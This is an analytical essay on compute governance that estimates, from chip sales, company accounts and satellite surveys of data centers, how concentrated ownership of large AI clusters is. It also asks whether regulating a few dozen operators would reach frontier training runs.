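# Who Owns the Largest AI Clusters, and Whether Governing a Few Dozen Operators Would Be Enough

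## The claim that governing a few dozen operators would be enough

Modern AI systems run on specialised processors, and a small number of technology companies own most of the world's supply. Governments have begun to use this hardware to influence AI by restricting its export, subsidising access to it and paying for more production at home. People in the field call computing power "compute" and these policies "compute governance".

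Any such policy has to settle whose chips it applies to. Covering all of them would mean dealing with every university, startup and hospital that owns some, in every country, and with chips made years before the rule existed. The alternative, targeted coverage, applies rules or safeguards only to the largest holders, perhaps a few dozen companies. Its appeal depends on the claim that these companies control nearly all the capacity that could train the most advanced AI models, and will continue to control it for some time.

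The case for starting with the largest holders is strongest for safeguards built into the hardware. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature in or around a chip that reports or limits where or how someone uses it. A chip might exchange timed messages with a server at a known location, so that the delay puts an upper bound on the distance between them. Another design would block full-speed links to more than a set number of other chips. Little of this is ready. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists checks on chip location, tamper-resistant hardware and the enforcement of usage limits among the field's unsolved problems, and calls many of the tools in its catalogue hypothetical. It also warns that a mechanism for monitoring the largest AI projects could be used to surveil individuals who use the same hardware legitimately. Both points favour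 a short list, because engineers can refit a limited number of large sites sooner than every server room, and smaller users such as hospitals would not have their chips monitored.

### Chips, clusters and the parties behind them

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU or an Amazon Trainium. Developers use these chips for training, which means setting a model's internal numbers, or weights, by running huge amounts of data through it, and for inference, which means running the trained model to produce answers.

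Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results, so developers wire them into a cluster, a group of AI chips networked closely enough to work on one job. For inference, a single copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), but companies run so many copies that inference takes most of the total computing power. The paper cites an old estimate by Amazon's cloud division that inference made up 90% of the division's workload.

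Adding up different kinds of chips requires a common unit. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI hardware, converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022. It divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, or uses 16-bit speed if the chip does not support 8-bit arithmetic. Using fewer bits makes calculations faster but less precise. Google's seventh-generation TPU counts as about 2.3 H100e, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million. The unit leaves out memory and networking, which also affect how useful a chip is for training. US export rules use another measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. For an H100, that is roughly 1,000 times 16, or about 16,000.

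A single cluster can involve up to three companies. The owner holds the chips, the operator runs the facility, and the user runs workloads there. OpenAI and Anthropic use enormous amounts of compute but, according to Epoch AI, rent the vast majority of it, mainly from cloud companies. Epoch AI counts those cloud companies as the owners of the chips. Most large owners are either hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) or neoclouds, which are newer and smaller companies, such as CoreWeave, that mainly rent out AI chips.

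Even a company that trains its own models may rent a cluster to another company. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company (formerly xAI), owns the Colossus 1 site in Memphis, which has 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 newer GB200s. Tom's Hardware reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* that Musk found the mixture inefficient for training and rented the site to Anthropic for inference. A rule for owners would apply to SpaceXAI there, while a rule for users would apply to Anthropic. The phrase "a few dozen operators" doesn't distinguish owners from users, and most of the available counts are of owners.

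### The 2024 argument for governing compute

Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, gave the argument for targeted coverage its standard form. They compared compute with data, algorithms and skilled people, the other things an AI developer needs. Once a researcher publishes an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and regulators cannot reliably measure talent. Sastry and colleagues argued that chips differ from these other inputs in four respects.

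AI chips are detectable, because large-scale AI work needs big buildings, cooling and a lot of power. A supercomputer with 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. The chips are excludable, because whoever holds one can keep others from using it, as a last resort by unplugging it. They are quantifiable, because an inspector can count them and look up their specifications. They also come from very few suppliers. TSMC manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML makes, and Nvidia at the time had over 90% of the market for data-center GPU design.

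Few companies make AI chips, but that does not show that few companies own them, since Nvidia could in principle sell to a hundred thousand small buyers. The paper's separate evidence on ownership is more limited. It reports that a significant fraction of the compute for frontier models is in a relatively small number of data centers, and that outside China most of the data centers able to train large models belonged to a few cloud providers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It also cites an estimate that only about 140 data centers in the 100-megawatt class existed in 2023.

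Sastry and colleagues also did not claim that governing the large holders would be enough for every purpose. They recommend leaving small-scale compute out of regulation, partly to protect privacy, while accepting that a specialised model that needs little compute could still be dangerous, and that anyone who obtains a trained model's weights can run a copy on modest hardware. The claim about a few dozen operators can therefore only mean that governing them would be enough to reach frontier training runs, those that use about as much computation as the largest of their time.

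### Five premises

Even with that restriction, targeted coverage needs more than the four properties. Spelled out, the case has five premises:

1. Frontier training needs very large clusters.
2. Few operators hold clusters of that size.
3. Governments can identify those operators and reach them by law.
4. Nobody can readily combine the remaining chips for a frontier run.
5. All this stays true for long enough to matter.

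If small clusters are enough to train a frontier model, or if someone can pool scattered chips, then the exempt holders could train one themselves. If many operators have large clusters, the list of operators to govern is no longer short. If some operators are outside the reach of any cooperating government, even a complete list may do little. The last premise, that the pattern of ownership will last, matters because laws and chip designs take years, so a favourable pattern in 2026 is of limited use if it ends by 2029.

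### How large a cluster a frontier run needs

One example of a "very large" training run is xAI's Grok 4, which had the largest published estimate of any run as of September 2025, at 5×10^26 operations. The RAND Forecasting Initiative treated Grok 4 as the record when it asked forecasters, in *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), whether anyone would reach 10^27 operations before June 2027.

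At its peak an H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. In a real run the chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so suppose that they achieve 40% of the peak. A hundred days contain 8.64×10^6 seconds. One chip then delivers

10^15 × 0.40 × 8.64×10^6 ≈ 3.46×10^21 operations,

and the whole run needs

5×10^26 ÷ 3.46×10^21 ≈ 145,000 H100s.

The reference run is 5×10^26 operations in 100 days on about 145,000 H100s. The servers alone would draw about 185 megawatts, based on Sastry and colleagues' figure of 10.2 kilowatts for a server of eight H100s.

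The number of H100s needed depends heavily on the assumptions. At 30% utilisation it rises to about 193,000. If the developer uses 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 handles twice as fast, it falls to about 72,000. If training lasted a full year, about 40,000 would be enough, even at 16-bit precision. Epoch AI finds in *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* that training runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year, but considers runs longer than a year unlikely under current conditions. A holder of 40,000 H100s may therefore be large enough for a run of this size, though it would finish long after its competitors.

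Epoch AI's estimate of 5×10^26 operations for Grok 4 is uncertain because it is based largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI describes as often vague. Many developers publish too little for a direct calculation, so Epoch AI often infers training compute from a model's benchmark scores. That method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI tested it on models whose compute it knew. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is one of the better-documented cases, at 3.8×10^25 operations, about a thirteenth of the Grok 4 figure.

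No later published estimate has replaced Grok 4 as the largest known training run, and Epoch AI's summary of its own findings still listed it as the largest in September 2026. This is weak evidence that no larger run has happened, because the same summary had an outdated entry for the largest data center. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth of frontier training compute at five times a year since 2020. If that rate had held from Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest runs would have used about 3.7×10^27 operations by October 2026, enough to occupy about a million H100s for 100 days. This extrapolation is only a rough guide, because individual developers do not follow the trend smoothly. By Epoch AI's analysis, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. The reference run is safest to treat as a minimum, since at least one company appears to have reached that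 size in 2025 and current frontier runs may be several times larger.

The figure also leaves out the experiments that come before a final run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more total compute than GPT-4.5, including experiments, even though its final run was smaller. A frontier developer therefore wants more chips than the reference run implies, but the extra chips don't have to be in the same cluster.

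A harder problem for the premise about size is that more compute does not always produce a more capable model. Transformer notes in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not judge it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. If better methods let a developer match the frontier with a tenth of the chips, large clusters would no longer be necessary for the most capable models, which are presumably the ones regulators care about.

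### What bears on the other premises

Evidence about who holds the large clusters comes in two main forms, and neither is sufficient alone. Chip sales and company accounts show roughly how much each company has bought; Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers held about 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025. These figures don't show whether a company's million chips are in one place or spread across fifty sites. Satellite images and building permits provide some of that information. The largest site known to Epoch AI is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, at an estimated 1.5 million H100e, or room for about ten reference runs at once. Any list of operators is less certain below the hyperscalers. Epoch AI names CoreWeave, Nebius, Nscale and Lambda and says there are at least dozens more neoclouds, so limiting the list to "a few dozen operators" means choosing a cutoff.

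Identifying an operator is a separate task from binding it to rules. Sastry and colleagues expect most data centers to be easy to find on satellite images. They concede that an owner could hide one underground or inside another industrial facility, and that most large data centers hold general-purpose machines, so an image of a building may not show whether it contains AI chips. Knowing the owner also does not show what its customers are computing, so the paper discusses rules that would require cloud companies to verify their customers and report heavy use. The other relevant evidence is legal: company filings, export licences, and the text of regulations. Some chip holders have strong reasons to avoid all of these. Epoch AI keeps a separate estimate of Nvidia chips that reached mainland China in breach of US export controls.

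Whether anyone could combine the remaining chips is mostly a question of engineering. Links between distant sites are slower than links inside a building, and chips do no useful work while they wait for data. Developers have partly overcome this obstacle. Epoch AI reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 were each trained across several clusters. In both cases a leading developer joined up large sites, and a list of the biggest holders would probably still include such developers, provided the rule counts all of an owner's sites together. Joining the hardware of hundreds of unrelated small owners is a different problem, and a demonstration of it at frontier scale would weaken the case for governing only a few dozen operators more than almost any other finding. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this risk to their own argument, noting that decentralised training on lower-quality chips could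 make AI development harder to detect.

How long the premises hold depends on growth rates. By Epoch AI's figures, frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year, while the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If both rates continued, each frontier run would use a larger share of new supply than the one before, and fewer companies could attempt one. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. Once runs stop getting longer, developers will have to add chips faster or spread runs over more clusters to maintain that growth.

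A fixed size threshold becomes outdated under the same conditions. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) dated the first model above 10^26 operations to February 2025 and projected about 30 notable ones by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The 2027 projection ranged from about 10 to about 80, depending mainly on investment and on how many developers keep up with the leaders. On any of these paths, being able to carry out the reference run in 2030 would no longer be enough to put a company at the frontier. A list limited to the frontier can stay short only if the threshold keeps rising, and each increase removes clusters that once counted as dangerous.

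### Three totals to measure against

Coverage is the share of a specified total of compute that a rule or safeguard applies to. A statement that the top companies hold 70% of compute is hard to use without knowing which total it refers to, and there are at least three possible totals.

One possible total is all the AI chips in the world. It is the most convenient because analysts can estimate it from sales, but it includes chips in installations far too small for a frontier training run. A rule could therefore miss a large share of these chips and still cover nearly all frontier training capacity.

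The claim about a few dozen operators concerns only the compute in clusters big enough for a frontier run, which means at least 145,000 H100e given the reference run and its 100-day limit. Estimating that total requires knowledge of individual sites, and Epoch AI says its survey of large data centers still covers only a minority of the world's estimated AI compute.

One can also count the compute that leading developers use, whoever owns it. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI distinguishes how much compute exists, who owns it and who uses it. In September 2026 it began publishing estimates of use by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Epoch AI cautions in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) that these estimates do not measure what the developers own, since some of them mainly rent. The estimates include inference and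 research as well as training, but Epoch AI still thinks that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI.

The share of compute that a rule covers can vary widely depending on which compute is counted. Suppose, as an invented example, that the world has 100 units of AI compute, of which 40 are in clusters large enough for a frontier training run, and that the leading developers use 30. A rule binds five owners who have 70 units between them, including 38 of the 40 in large clusters. But the developers rent 12 of their 30 units from companies the rule doesn't bind, mostly in smaller clusters for inference. The rule then covers 70% of all AI compute, 95% of the compute in large clusters and 60% of what the leading developers use. The 95% figure is the relevant one for concerns about unsupervised frontier training, while the 60% figure is more relevant to how developers deploy their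 models.

Even the right percentage needs to be reported with the absolute amount of compute left out. A single omitted site the size of Colossus 2 would have enough compute for ten reference runs, even if it were a small share of the total.

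## What chip sales and company accounts show about ownership

Chipmakers don't publish how many chips each customer has bought, and customers rarely do. The fullest public estimates come from two Epoch AI datasets. AI Chip Sales covers how many chips each maker has sold, and AI Chip Owners divides those chips among the companies that bought them. Epoch AI builds both from company accounts, press reports and public analyst research.

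### From revenue to chip counts

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter but only partly discloses which chips it came from. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the sales data splits each quarter's revenue among chip models, using remarks by Nvidia's executives on earnings calls, and divides each part by an estimated price. It estimates that the Hopper generation (the H100 and the later H200) brought in about $126 billion through October 2025. That is 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000. The price is uncertain because published figures for an H100 range from about $20,000 to $40,000, and some include the rest of the server.

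Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, gave figures that can be used to check Epoch AI's model. He said that, excluding China, Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and the equivalent of 3 million chips of the next generation, Blackwell, through October 2025. Epoch AI's estimates were 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its Blackwell estimate is about 15% below Huang's figure, and Epoch AI lists possible reasons without settling on one. Since a Blackwell chip counts for roughly 2.5 H100e, the missing chips could amount to about a million H100e.

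Epoch AI estimates how many TPUs Google has from the revenue of Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips and sells them to Google. Broadcom took in about $20 billion from AI semiconductors in 2025, of which Epoch AI attributes roughly $12 billion to TPUs. Epoch AI estimates the price of each TPU by adding Broadcom's profit margin to an estimate of what the chip costs to make. At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. Epoch AI's median estimate for the seventh-generation TPU is $12,000, while outside estimates run from $8,000 to $13,000. If the actual price is lower than Epoch AI's estimate, Google has more chips than Epoch AI calculates.

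Such estimates can be far off. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated the stock of Trainium2, Amazon's main AI chip, at 2.5 million, based on evidence about two large Amazon sites and on analysts' research. A month later Amazon said that 1.4 million had "landed". Epoch AI then replaced its estimate, which was about 1.8 times as high, with Amazon's number.

Epoch AI estimates that the makers it covers sold more than 10 million H100e in 2025 and about 20 million in total. Its first release, *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, had put the total at more than 15 million. The count leaves out chips from Intel, Cerebras and other smaller suppliers, and chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. Epoch AI thinks the omitted chips probably make up less than 10% of the world's AI compute, though it calls its research on them relatively shallow.

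### From chip counts to owners

Nvidia's sales are the hardest to divide by owner, because Nvidia has many customers and often sells through server makers such as Dell. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership data starts with what Nvidia has disclosed about its largest buyers. Between mid-2024 and mid-2025, Nvidia attributed about half of its data-center revenue to large cloud providers in most quarters for which it gave a figure. Epoch AI interprets "large cloud providers" as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, but not Meta, which had no cloud business. For the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia instead said its top five "cloud providers and hyperscalers" accounted for slightly over 50%.

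Analysts have estimated how that half divides among the companies. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, 9.3% to Meta, 7.5% to Amazon and 5.6% to Google's parent, Alphabet. The research firm Omdia instead estimated that in 2024 Microsoft bought 485,000 chips, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000, Google 169,000 and Oracle 125,000. Epoch AI averages the two sets of shares, then divides by 0.88, because data centers brought in about 88% of Nvidia's revenue and the hyperscalers presumably don't buy gaming cards. That division alone turns Microsoft's 19% of total revenue into about 21% of data-center revenue.

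These estimates cover only the period up to early 2025, so Epoch AI uses capital spending to extend them. If Meta's share had stayed at 11%, a smaller fraction of its capital spending would have gone to Nvidia in 2025, which is implausible for a company rapidly expanding its AI data centers. Epoch AI therefore raises Meta's share to about 13%. Oracle's capital spending was about half of Meta's, but Oracle leases its buildings and spends nearly all of the money on equipment, so Epoch AI estimates its share at 7–8%. It estimates about 9% each for Amazon and Google. Epoch AI adjusts the shares until their sum agrees with Nvidia's statements.

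A last correction allows for bulk discounts. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers pay 5–10% less for servers than neoclouds do. If hyperscalers make up a share h of the market and get a discount d, a dollar of their spending buys

(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

times as many chips as it would at the average price. With h at 0.5 and d at 0.1, that is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. Epoch AI raises the hyperscalers' chip counts by 3–6% accordingly.

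The estimate of the five companies' combined share is more reliable than the estimate for any one of them, because Nvidia has repeatedly disclosed something close to the total. The split between Amazon and Google is much less certain, and Epoch AI treats their shares as equal partly because it lacks the evidence to separate them. An error in that split would matter little to a rule that applied to both companies.

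Ownership of the other makers' chips takes less work to estimate. Epoch AI assigns all TPUs through 2025 to Google, all Trainium chips to Amazon and all Huawei chips to Chinese companies as a group. For AMD, it relies on a single Omdia estimate that Meta bought about half the units of AMD's main AI chip in 2024 and Microsoft about 30%.

Nearly every input is a range. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Meta accounted for 30–60% of AMD's 2025 sales. Epoch uses Monte Carlo models, which draw a random value from each range, calculate the resulting holdings and repeat the process thousands of times. The published estimate is the median result, and the interval around it runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The interval is reliable only if the researchers chose good ranges for the inputs.

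### What the five hyperscalers hold

The five hyperscalers held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024, according to the current edition of Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI starts the series in 2024 because its TPU data begin in 2023, and it left out the first quarter of 2026 because the figures were not yet final. An earlier edition, summarised in Epoch AI's newsletter, showed the share rising from about 60% to about two-thirds. The rise is similar in both editions, but the levels differ by three or four points, which is a reason not to rely on the exact figure of 71%.

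Google is the largest owner. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), it holds around 5 million H100e, or about a quarter of the world total. TPUs account for almost 4 million of that (interval: 3.1 to 4.5 million). Meta holds roughly a tenth of the world total, since it has bought 11–13% of Nvidia's data-center hardware and a large share of AMD's much smaller output.

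The hyperscalers own around 60% of Nvidia compute, which is lower than their share of all compute. Chips designed in-house explain most of the difference. Hyperscalers own all of Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which add up to nearly 5 million H100e. If the five also own 60% of the other 15 million, or 9 million, they have about 14 million out of 20 million, or 70%.

### Chips that bypass Nvidia

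A government might regulate AI hardware through Nvidia, for example by requiring it to build location checks into its chips or report its large customers. Such a rule would miss about a quarter of the world's AI compute in TPUs and Trainium chips alone, including most of what the largest owner has. A rule that applied to owners would cover those chips regardless of who made them.

Hardware-enabled mechanisms pose another difficulty because Google and Amazon would have to design into their own chips the safeguards meant to constrain them. Outside suppliers still take part in production, and their records could give a regulator some independent evidence for checking the chip counts that Google and Amazon report. Broadcom does the physical design of Google's TPUs and places the orders with TSMC, and Amazon works with the design firms Marvell and Alchip.

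The assumption that companies keep the chips they design for themselves was already weakening in 2026. Anthropic, which had until then rented TPUs, placed $21 billion of orders with Broadcom for chips of its own. Broadcom's chief executive spoke of 1 gigawatt of TPU compute for Anthropic in 2026, which Epoch AI converts to about 600,000 chips. At 2.3 H100e each, that would be nearly 1.4 million H100e. Epoch AI cautions that the data center apparently tied to the deal has a complicated ownership structure, so the legal owner may not be Anthropic.

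### Who owns the rest

Assuming a world total of 20 million H100e, estimated ownership at the end of 2025 was roughly as follows. The last row is the remainder.

| Owner | H100e | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers | 14.2 million | 71% |
| Chinese companies, official purchases | 1 million | 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.55 million | 3% |
| Everyone else | 3.4 million | 17% |

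CoreWeave is the best-documented owner in the table because it is a listed company that does little except rent out AI chips. It reported 53,000 chips and 70 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts a year later. The increase works out to 1,472 watts per added chip, in line with an H100 plus its share of the server and other equipment. For 2025, CoreWeave disclosed only its power capacity, which reached 850 megawatts. Epoch AI converts that increase into chips by assuming that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chip models as Nvidia's other customers outside China. It estimates that CoreWeave has 520,000 chips in all, including about 79,000 still waiting for power. To check this estimate, Epoch AI calculated that the installed chips should have earned $4.9 billion in rental income in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

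Epoch AI estimates SpaceXAI's holdings by adding up the capacity of the two Colossus sites in Memphis, rather than starting from chip sales. This probably understates what the company owns, because it counts chips only once they are running or close to it.

The 5% for Chinese companies covers Nvidia and AMD chips bought through official channels and Huawei's own chips. Huawei's output is uncertain. Epoch AI assumes it was about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, based mainly on SemiAnalysis, while the US Commerce Department put it at only 200,000, which may exclude chips with foreign-made parts. Epoch AI doesn't break the Chinese total down by company, so the total doesn't show how many Chinese operators a government would have to regulate.

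Smuggling adds to that total. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips reached mainland China in breach of US export controls in 2024 and 2025. Its median estimate for official Nvidia sales there since 2022 is 400,000 H100e. With the smuggled chips included, Chinese companies would hold between 6% and 13% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI assumes that these chips did not come from the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or SpaceXAI, and most seem to have passed through server assemblers or smaller Asian cloud companies. They would therefore fall mainly under "everyone else" in the table, and could make up as much as half of that row.

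Neoclouds probably own most of the other compute in that row. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 US and European neoclouds combined, which suggests that the typical neocloud is small. Epoch AI's *FAQ* also lists enterprises that buy chips for their own use and scientific institutions such as the US national laboratories. Tesla reported 120,000 H100e of training capacity in September 2025, slightly less than the reference run requires. El Capitan, a supercomputer at a US national laboratory, has about 44,500 AMD chips intended mainly for scientific computing.

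"Sovereign AI" overlaps with these categories. Nvidia uses the term for computing projects that a government outside the United States promotes for national reasons, and it attributed about 15% of its 2025 data-center revenue to them, mostly from customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Companies own most of the hardware, and many of them are neoclouds, so adding the 15% to an estimate for neoclouds would count many chips twice. A regulator would also usually deal with a private operator, though one whose government has a stake in its success.

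At most 37 companies could have owned enough chips for the reference run at the end of 2025. Seven of these are the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI. Chinese companies and the owners in the last row together held about 4.4 million H100e, enough for 30 more owners with 145,000 each. The true number is surely lower, because this calculation leaves no chips for anyone smaller. A list of "a few dozen" would thus have been long enough for the reference run, provided that a government could identify the right companies. If a developer were willing to train for a full year on 40,000 H100s, as many as 117 companies could have qualified. The maximum also rises as sales add to the world's stock.

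### Nvidia's sales in 2026

Nvidia's accounts extend beyond Epoch AI's ownership series. In its *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in May, Nvidia introduced a new split of its data-center revenue into two categories. "Hyperscale" covers public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, and the other covers AI clouds, industry and enterprise. Three months later, Nvidia moved one unnamed company into Hyperscale, citing a change in that company's business model, and revised the earlier quarters to match. The Hyperscale shares before and after the move are calculated from Nvidia's original and revised figures, respectively. For the quarter ending in October 2026, the total comes from Nvidia and the split from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

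| Quarter ending | Data-center revenue | Hyperscale share, original | Hyperscale share, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $51.2 billion | 59% | 69% |
| January 2026 | $62.3 billion | 54% | 68% |
| April 2026 | $75.2 billion | 50% | 57% |
| July 2026 | $89.0 billion | – | 55% |
| October 2026 | $107.6 billion | – | 56% |

The hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's sales was lower in 2026 than in late 2025. Nvidia's sales to them grew by 71% in the year to October 2026, while its sales to other data-center customers grew by 195%. These figures don't show whether the hyperscalers' share of all AI compute fell, because they exclude Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

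The revision also shows that sales outside the five hyperscalers can be highly concentrated. In the quarter ending in January 2026, the company that Nvidia reclassified accounted for $8.4 billion, or about 13% of data-center revenue. It is probably not one of Epoch AI's five, because the original Hyperscale share of 54% already fits Nvidia's statement that its top five customers made up slightly over half. If so, a rule for the five hyperscalers would have missed one of Nvidia's biggest buyers unless it also named that company.

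Some of the other growth does involve many owners. On the May call, Nvidia said its revenue from AI clouds had more than tripled in a year and its sovereign revenue had risen by more than 80%. It also said its partners had over 80 data centers larger than 10 megawatts, nearly twice as many as a year earlier. But 10 megawatts is a low threshold, enough for fewer than 8,000 H100s at the server power assumed for the reference run.

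### Joint ownership, delays and location

Epoch AI assigns ownership informally, by which company appears to control the chips, and advises against using its figures to value assets. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI credits all of it to SpaceXAI. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Oracle reportedly buys the computing hardware, Crusoe and Blue Owl own or co-own the site, and OpenAI uses the chips. Epoch AI counts the chips as Oracle's. A law would need a stricter definition of ownership, or companies could avoid its threshold by placing chips in joint ventures.

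Sales figures also include chips that aren't running yet. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and the finished cluster may start work weeks or months later. Some of the chips in the 71% were therefore not yet running at the end of 2025. The ownership figures leave out chips that Nvidia hadn't delivered, and it held $21 billion of inventory at that time.

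Epoch AI considers the H100e conversion most accurate for training, where speed usually matters more than memory. The ownership shares are therefore a better guide to training capacity than to inference capacity.

The largest gap in the ownership data is that they don't record which country a chip is in, and US hyperscalers commonly build data centers abroad. Google's 5 million H100e would be enough for about 34 reference runs, but only if Google kept them in large enough clusters.

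## What satellite images and building permits show about the largest sites

Researchers look for a company's data centers to find out where it keeps its chips and whether enough of them are in one place for a frontier training run.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025), the first large public survey, depended on what owners chose to disclose. It covers 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025, using data mainly from company announcements, a ranking of the world's supercomputers and a dataset of notable AI models. It included systems with at least 1% of the performance of the most powerful AI supercomputer at the time. Companies' share of total performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell below 20%. The United States had about 75% of the total and China 15%.

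Those shares come from a dataset that captured only 10–20% of the world's capacity and about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs. Pilz and colleagues believe the distribution is still broadly representative, though they mention Google's TPUs as one gap, and a survey of public statements can easily miss secretive owners. Epoch AI has since replaced the dataset with a survey that relies more on satellite images and building permits.

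### From a building to a chip count

Epoch AI learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media. It learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi, for example, from The New York Times. Its analysts then spotted freshly cleared land on satellite images of Madison County, found buildings there that could be data centers, and matched them to an Amazon site they had already studied in Indiana. Large cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse.

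Nearly all the electricity that chips draw ends up as heat, so the cooling equipment is a guide to the power. Epoch AI fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its size and its fans. It then calculates

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead,

where IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model puts their capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building gives a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. At the standard conversion of 3 gallons a minute to 4,396 watts, that is 211.7 megawatts.

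Permits also show what a company intends to build. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so a developer normally needs an air-quality permit that states the number and size of the generators. Their combined capacity often matches the site's peak demand, though less reliably at the largest AI sites. Some applications include blueprints and the owner's name.

The last step converts power into chips:

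Chip quantity = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead).

The two overheads cover everything else that draws IT power, such as ordinary processors, memory and networking. For Meta's Aiken site, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists 129 megawatts, 58,300 Nvidia B300 chips and 147,000 H100e, or about 2.2 kilowatts and 2.5 H100e per chip. Where the owner hasn't disclosed the chip model, Epoch AI infers it from its own estimates of what that company was buying a quarter earlier. The survey therefore depends partly on the sales data, and a mistake about a company's purchases can carry over to the estimates for its sites.

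Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its worst errors come from misreading the equipment. It once mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Comparing several sources for one site helps catch such mistakes. For Stargate Abilene in Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts of total power per building, and settled on 147.

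Researchers can also use images to check owners' claims. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that when Musk announced the site had reached a gigawatt, an image published by Epoch AI's researchers showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that announcements didn't match visible activity in its two case studies, the first Colossus site and a data center in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. Its author had worked on Epoch AI's survey, so the two efforts are not entirely separate.

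### The five largest sites

By late November 2026, Epoch AI's survey covered 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. When it launched a year earlier, it covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the survey covered 45% of deployed AI compute, with a 90% interval from 30% to 78%. The interval is wide partly because the estimate compares the compute at the surveyed sites with the compute of all AI chips sold, and both totals are uncertain.

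The five largest sites by compute are all in the United States. The last column shows each site's compute divided by the 145,000 H100e of the reference run.

| Site | Chip owner | H100e | IT power | Reference runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | 10.2 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | 7.0 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | 5.6 |
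| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW | 5.3 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW | 5.3 |

The five sites have about 4.85 million H100e in total, and each has a different owner. They account for 28% of the survey's IT power. If they account for a similar share of the survey's compute, they hold roughly an eighth of the AI compute deployed worldwide. New Carlisle ranks second by power but third by compute because its hardware delivers about 790 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 1,240 at Abilene.

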